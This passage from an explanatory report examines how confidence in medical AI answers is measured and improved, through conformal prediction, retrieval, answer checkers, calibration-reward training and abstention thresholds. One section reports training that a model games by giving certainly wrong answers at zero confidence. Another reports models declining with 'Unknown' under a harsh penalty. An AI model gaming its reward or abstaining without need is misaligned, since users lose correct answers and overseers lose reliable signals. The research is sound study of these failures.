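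If the 180th score is 0.65, the set contains every diagnosis given in at least 35% of the answers. For a patient whose answers are 70% pulmonary embolism, 20% pneumonia and 10% heart attack, the set contains only pulmonary embolism. If the 180th score were 0.85, the set would also contain pneumonia.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient is like the 199 earlier ones, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 180 is 180/200, or 90%. The set will therefore contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, because a poor model produces larger sets.

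The 90% is an average over many possible groups of reference cases. With one group of 199, the long-run rate would usually be between about 86% and 94%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and 45% of those with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, the overall rate is 90%, and the hospital has met its target. But for a patient with a rare disease, the set is more likely than not to omit the right diagnosis.

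Moving the software to another hospital breaks the guarantee because the new patients are not like the reference cases. At a referral centre where half of the patients had rare diseases, the same software's rate would fall to 70%. A new version of the model or a different style of writing notes could also invalidate the cut-off. Even the wording of a record could matter, since *Calibrated?* found that mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation can distort a model's accuracy and confidence. The hospital would have to collect new reference cases after such a change, but nothing about the old cut-off would show that it was out of date.

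With free text, the set is also limited to the model's own answers, so it cannot contain a diagnosis the model never gives. If the true diagnosis is missing from all 20 answers in more than 10% of cases, no cut-off can reach the 90% target.

Testoni and Calixto tried conformal prediction with a 90% target on 870 questions from six specialties.

| | Sets containing the right answer | Average number of answers in a set |
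|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

The paper attributes Llama's shortfall to overconfidence and to differences between the reference and test questions. Overconfidence alone should not break the guarantee, since the cut-off would adjust to it. However, if the sets contained only options that Llama had chosen, its tendency to repeat the same wrong answer could explain the shortfall. OpenBioLLM-70B met the target overall but reached only 86.2% on infectious diseases.

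### Access, cost and the errors each method misses

| Method | Access needed | Cost for each question | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | One answer | Wrong answers with predictable wording |
| Semantic entropy | Text of the answers | About ten answers, plus grouping | Errors the model repeats |
| Agreement between models | Several models | One answer from each | Errors the models share |
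| MedConf | Text of the answers and a medical library | A search and several prompts | Wrong diagnoses that fit the symptoms |
| Recalibration | Confidence scores and reference cases | Almost nothing once fitted | Wrong answers that already rank above right ones |
| Conformal prediction | Scores or repeated answers, and reference cases | About 20 answers in the version above | Diagnoses the model never gives, and failures in small groups of patients |

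The computation needed for repeated answers depends mainly on how much text the model generates. In Byun and colleagues' tests, ten short answers to an open question took about 72 tokens, fewer than two answers with a stated confidence took. In Han and colleagues' study, ten GPT-5 answers used about 64,000 tokens, including the images and prompts. A hospital could run the first procedure on every question but might reserve the second for difficult cases.

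Recalibration and conformal prediction both rely on another score. If that score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, recalibration gives nearly every answer the same percentage, and conformal prediction either gives sets too large to be useful or fails to reach its target. The choice of score therefore matters more than the choice between these two methods.

Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest for these methods to detect. Han and colleagues' combined score can flag such an error if the model also states low confidence in it, and MedConf can if the patient's symptoms don't fit. If the model states high confidence and the symptoms fit, only another source of information, such as a further test, is likely to reveal the error.

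## Reducing confident errors: retrieval, checking, training and abstention

Asking a model again does not help when it repeats the same confident mistake. Software can bring in outside information by searching a medical library before the model answers, or by checking the finished answer against a source. Developers can also train a model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong, or to decline some questions. A hospital needs to know whether a remedy reduces errors, overconfidence or both, because someone must still check the answers of a model that is less confident but wrong just as often.

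### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search to the process of answering:

1. Software uses the question to search a collection of documents, such as a radiology reference or a hospital's own guidelines.
2. It selects the passages whose words or meaning are closest to the question.
3. It adds them to the prompt, and the model generates an answer from the question and passages together.

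Retrieval should help most with facts that appear in few training documents, because the model can take a dose from the retrieved passage instead of guessing it. But the answer then depends on what the search finds. If the question is about a patient with kidney failure and the passage gives the dose for healthy kidneys, the model may repeat that dose with full confidence.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could cause meaningful harm or delay if a doctor acted on them, and the researchers counted choosing one of these as a high-risk error. They asked each question repeatedly and measured each model's confidence by how consistent its answers were. The last column of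 the table counts high-risk errors with a confidence of at least 0.80.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report compiled from several searches | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
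| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

A single search reduced both high-risk errors and confident ones. The compiled report gave higher accuracy but did not reduce confident high-risk errors. About 78% of the remaining high-risk errors were confident, compared with 67% when the models had only the question. The rate of confident high-risk errors rose in 18 models and fell in 14. A well-organised report that points to the wrong diagnosis may lead a model to give the same wrong answer on every attempt.

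The clinician's explanation gives an upper limit on how much evidence can help, because its writer knew the correct answer. Even with this help, about 62% of the remaining high-risk errors were confident. Better evidence reduced the number of errors but did little to make the remaining ones less confident. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but raised confident high-risk errors by almost half.

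Adding as many passages as possible barely changed accuracy and increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depended more on these conditions than on the choice of model. The conditions accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy, and model family (such as Llama or Gemma) for only 9%. But two of the six conditions used an explanation written with knowledge of the answer, which probably accounts for most of that 43%. In the other four conditions, average accuracy ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%, while model families differed by about 18 points when given only the question. Another 42% of the variation came from differences between models in the same family, including differences in size. So these results don't show that a hospital's choice of model hardly matters.

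Extra computation helped little. When eight of the models answered repeatedly and the researchers took the majority answer, accuracy and error rates changed by less than one percentage point on average. Groups of three models that voted on each answer did no better, on average, than their best member. All three members chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, both with and without retrieved passages. Farajiamiri and colleagues rarely found strong agreement on a wrong answer among 34 models, so agreement among three is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

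By the paper's counts, 15 of the 200 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors when the models had no evidence, and all 34 models got one of these questions wrong. If a hospital could identify similar questions, it could send them to a specialist, whatever the model's confidence.

### Checking an answer against its source

A second program, usually another language model, can compare a finished answer with a source and flag statements that the source does not support. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, tested how well such checkers detect very small factual errors. They created 646 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing an error, usually a single changed word or number. In one pair, a finding about mortality in patients "with" head injuries becomes one about patients "without" them. In another, a threshold of 60 on a heart scan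 becomes 50.

Earlier tests often paired correct answers written by people with wrong answers written by a language model, so a checker could score well by recognising the writing style. On one such test, a simple classifier using only surface features of the text was right 80% to 88% of the time. On the new pairs, where GPT-4o wrote both answers, the classifier was right 31% to 56% of the time.

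Kwok and colleagues scored checkers with macro F1, which averages how well a checker identifies correct answers and how well it identifies fabricated ones. Random guessing scores about 50%, and giving every answer the same label scores 33%. The best score was about 60% without a source and 91% with the ideal passage. With a passage about something else, the score fell as low as 35%, which suggests that the checker was giving almost every answer the same label.

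Giving the checker the ideal passage makes detection look easier than it is, because finding that passage is the hardest part. If the passage gives a threshold of 60 and the answer gives 50, the checker only has to compare two numbers. In practice, software has to find the passage, and a checker that relies on a wrong passage can do worse than one with no passage.

One representative checker caught 76.5% of changed numbers but only 58.8% of changes that reversed a statement's meaning, such as "with" to "without". A reversed statement contains the same medical terms as the source, so detecting the reversal requires interpreting the source's claims about them.

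Kwok and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard that sent a case to a person if the question and passage shared too few important words. Half the passages were right and half were wrong. On the remaining cases, the checker's score rose from 61% to 74%. However, 99% of these cases had the right passage, compared with half of all cases, so the software must have sent at least about half of the cases to a person. The wrong passages were also easy to recognise, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. A real search is more likely to return a passage about the right drug but the wrong group of patients, which this safeguard could miss.

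These results matter less for ambient scribes, because the consultation transcript is nearly always the right source for the note. A checker still has to find the relevant sentence in a long conversation, and it cannot correct a drug name that the software transcribed incorrectly.

Checkers that examine each claim in a text also miss omissions. To find an omission, software has to start from the transcript and decide which facts were important enough to record. Fox and colleagues' automated reviewers looked for omissions but upheld a much smaller share of proposed omissions than of proposed dose errors, probably partly because their instructions were strict. A hospital could measure how many omissions a checker misses by removing facts from correct notes and counting how many of them the checker fails to flag.

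A model can also check its own work. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before answering reduced hallucinations. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested having models review their answers afterwards. Five small open models answered 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, then looked for the most significant error in each answer. If a model found one, it received an example of a similar past mistake with its correction and rewrote the answer. It kept the new version unless it judged that version worse. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the five models.

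The method cannot correct errors that the model fails to detect, which probably include many of its most confident ones. The study also did not test whether the review changed the models' confidence. Supplying more of the record may not help either, since one of the models, BioMistral-7B, answered 74.1% of questions correctly when given one discharge summary but only 38.9% when given three.

### Training with a calibration reward

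Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely, but a reward for correct answers alone gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

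The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

Suppose the model has settled on an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Once the model has chosen an answer, $p^2$ is fixed. The other term is never positive and is zero only when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and about 0.24 when it states 95%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

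Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on general questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to learn to recognise missing information. On new questions of the same kind, adding the calibration reward reduced overconfidence but not errors. ECE was 0.37 after training with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

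### Why rewarding only calibration fails

If the reward contains only the penalty, $-(q-y)^2$, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect at best $-0.6 \times 0.4$, or $-0.24$. It can get the maximum reward of zero, and be perfectly calibrated, by giving a useless answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A small Qwen model got 95% of the easier mathematics problems right after training with a reward for correct answers, but 0.03% after training with the calibration penalty alone.

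A reward that includes correctness can still fail if the penalty is too large. Doubling the penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula changes the best expected reward from $p^2$ to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. The model then does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. Accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. In some experiments, models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

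A doctor might prefer "Unknown" to a bad guess, but nobody had decided that 50% was the right threshold for abstaining, and the behaviour was hard to predict. The same doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another.

Developers can also choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the models' confidence shifted in the expected direction. A hospital might prefer a slightly underconfident model, but the reward that most strongly favoured underconfidence reduced accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

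### How far the training transfers to medicine

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a model on trivia and then tested it on medical examination questions. Their reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This punishes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier penalty does. A wrong answer loses 1.6 points at 80% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Although the reward covers only calibration, the model could not learn to give deliberately wrong answers, because training adjusted only the confidence it stated after generating each answer.

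*Just how sure are you?* trains models on medical images, using a direct measure of calibration error instead of reinforcement learning. Its training data include questions with the image blacked out. If removing the image lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the training pushes its confidence down by 30 points too.

The table compares the original models with the trained ones. The figures for *Just how sure are you?* are for MedGemma-4B.

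| Training method | Test questions | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Same kind as in training | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| | Six other tests, none medical | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia, as in training | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| | Medical examination questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| *Just how sure are you?* | Medical images, as in training | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
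| | Harder questions on medical images | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

The benefits of training on trivia carried over only partly to medical questions. The model's average confidence was much closer to its accuracy, and became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but an AUROC of 0.66 is still too low for a doctor to rely on. Accuracy barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.6%.

On the harder image questions, where the model was right only 23% of the time, training greatly reduced overconfidence. The lower confidence was a useful warning about the test as a whole, but discrimination stayed at chance, so confidence did not help identify the few correct answers. Medical fine-tuning had a similar effect on the Spanish examination.

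*CARE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about medical images, with separate rewards for correctness and calibration. It measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer, so training may make that probability better calibrated without changing the percentage the model outputs when asked how confident it is.

These experiments mostly used small open models with at most nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The benefit may differ for larger models. Training also needs questions whose answers software can mark, and exam answers are much easier to mark this way than diagnoses or treatment plans.

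### Training models to decline

Two papers from October 2026 describe training models to decline as well as to answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with retrieval, using a model that answers general questions from five retrieved passages. A right answer earns up to 1 point and a wrong one loses at least 1, with an extra penalty when the model's confidence does not match the outcome. The model therefore cannot gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Declining earns a positive reward if most of the model's other attempts at the same question were wrong, and a negative one if most were right.

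Across two models and three sets of questions, the average ECE fell by 30.8%, from about 0.35 to 0.24, which still leaves a lot of miscalibration. The next table shows how Llama-3-8B's answers changed on one set of factual questions. I calculated the percentages from the paper's scores.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | under 0.1% |
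| Fixed penalty for wrong answers (TruthRL) | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| *CalibraRL* | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with a fixed penalty, the new method gave about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about seven fewer right ones. That would be a good trade-off for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for questions about a clinic's opening hours. The model declined more than three-fifths of the questions, so most users would have had to look elsewhere for an answer.

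He et al. let the user choose how cautious the model should be. The prompt gives a target between 0 and 1, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that target. The reward uses the penalty derived in the theory section, so a wrong answer receives a larger penalty when the target is higher.

An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because the model behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues traced this to a common training step that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards. When the answers earn only two different rewards, one for being right and one for being wrong, rescaling removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Without this step, the model could learn from the size of the penalty.

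When He and colleagues raised the target from 10% to 90%, a model with four billion parameters declined 49% of questions, up from about 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the target.

When the researchers pooled all eight tests, a larger model fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. On one test of obscure facts, however, it fell short by an average of 37 points. Easier tests, where accuracy was often well above the target, offset this shortfall in the pooled average. As with conformal prediction, a good average could hide failures on rare diseases.

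None of the questions in these two papers came from a clinic, and neither method gives a guarantee. Both papers still suggest that developers can train models to decline to answer more often when the risk of error is high. For medical use, the target would have to depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### What abstention costs in 1,000 answers

A hospital can also make an existing model abstain by setting a confidence threshold and sending every answer below it to a person. This does not change the model's answers or its confidence. The threshold prevents low-confidence errors from reaching a patient unchecked, but it also withholds correct answers that fall below it.

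The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right and 150 wrong.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 600 | 20 |
| 0.80 to below 0.95 | 180 | 50 |
| Below 0.80 | 70 | 80 |

The hospital considers two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers released (coverage) | 850 (85%) | 620 (62%) |
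| Wrong answers released | 70 (8.2% of those released) | 20 (3.2%) |
| Wrong answers withheld | 80 | 130 |
| Right answers withheld | 70 | 250 |
| Cases sent to a person | 150 | 380 |

The lower threshold is worthwhile because it stops 80 errors and withholds 70 right answers. Raising it to 0.95 stops another 50 errors but withholds another 180 right answers, or 3.6 for each error it stops. The increase is worthwhile only if releasing an error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as withholding a right answer.

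Real confidence scores may work much worse. In Wind and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors that models made without evidence had a confidence of at least 0.80, so a 0.80 threshold would have released them.

The benefit also depends on who handles the other cases. At five minutes each, 150 cases take 12.5 hours and 380 take almost 32. If a hospital sets a high threshold without adding staff, doctors may rush the reviews or patients may wait longer.

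The doctor who reviews deferred cases will also make mistakes. If the doctor gets 15% of them wrong, there are about 93 total errors at the lower threshold and 77 at the higher one. If the doctor gets 30% wrong, the totals are 115 and 134, so the higher threshold produces more errors. In this example, raising the threshold reduces errors only if the doctor's error rate on deferred cases is below about 22%, which is the model's error rate on the 230 extra cases that would be deferred.

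Reviewers need enough information to do better than the software. Kwok and colleagues asked three people with biomedical training to identify the fabricated answers in a sample of their pairs, using only a retrieved extract. The three reviewers' majority verdict scored 53.3%, barely better than chance. A doctor who receives a deferred case should therefore have the full record, the original source and the reason the software deferred it.

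A general practice might send questions that a model declines to answer to a pharmacist or a specialist, but a patient who uses a chatbot at home may have nobody else to ask. If someone asks about chest pain at night, "I don't know" is dangerous unless the reply also tells them how to get urgent care, because they may otherwise wait until morning or try another chatbot that answers every question.
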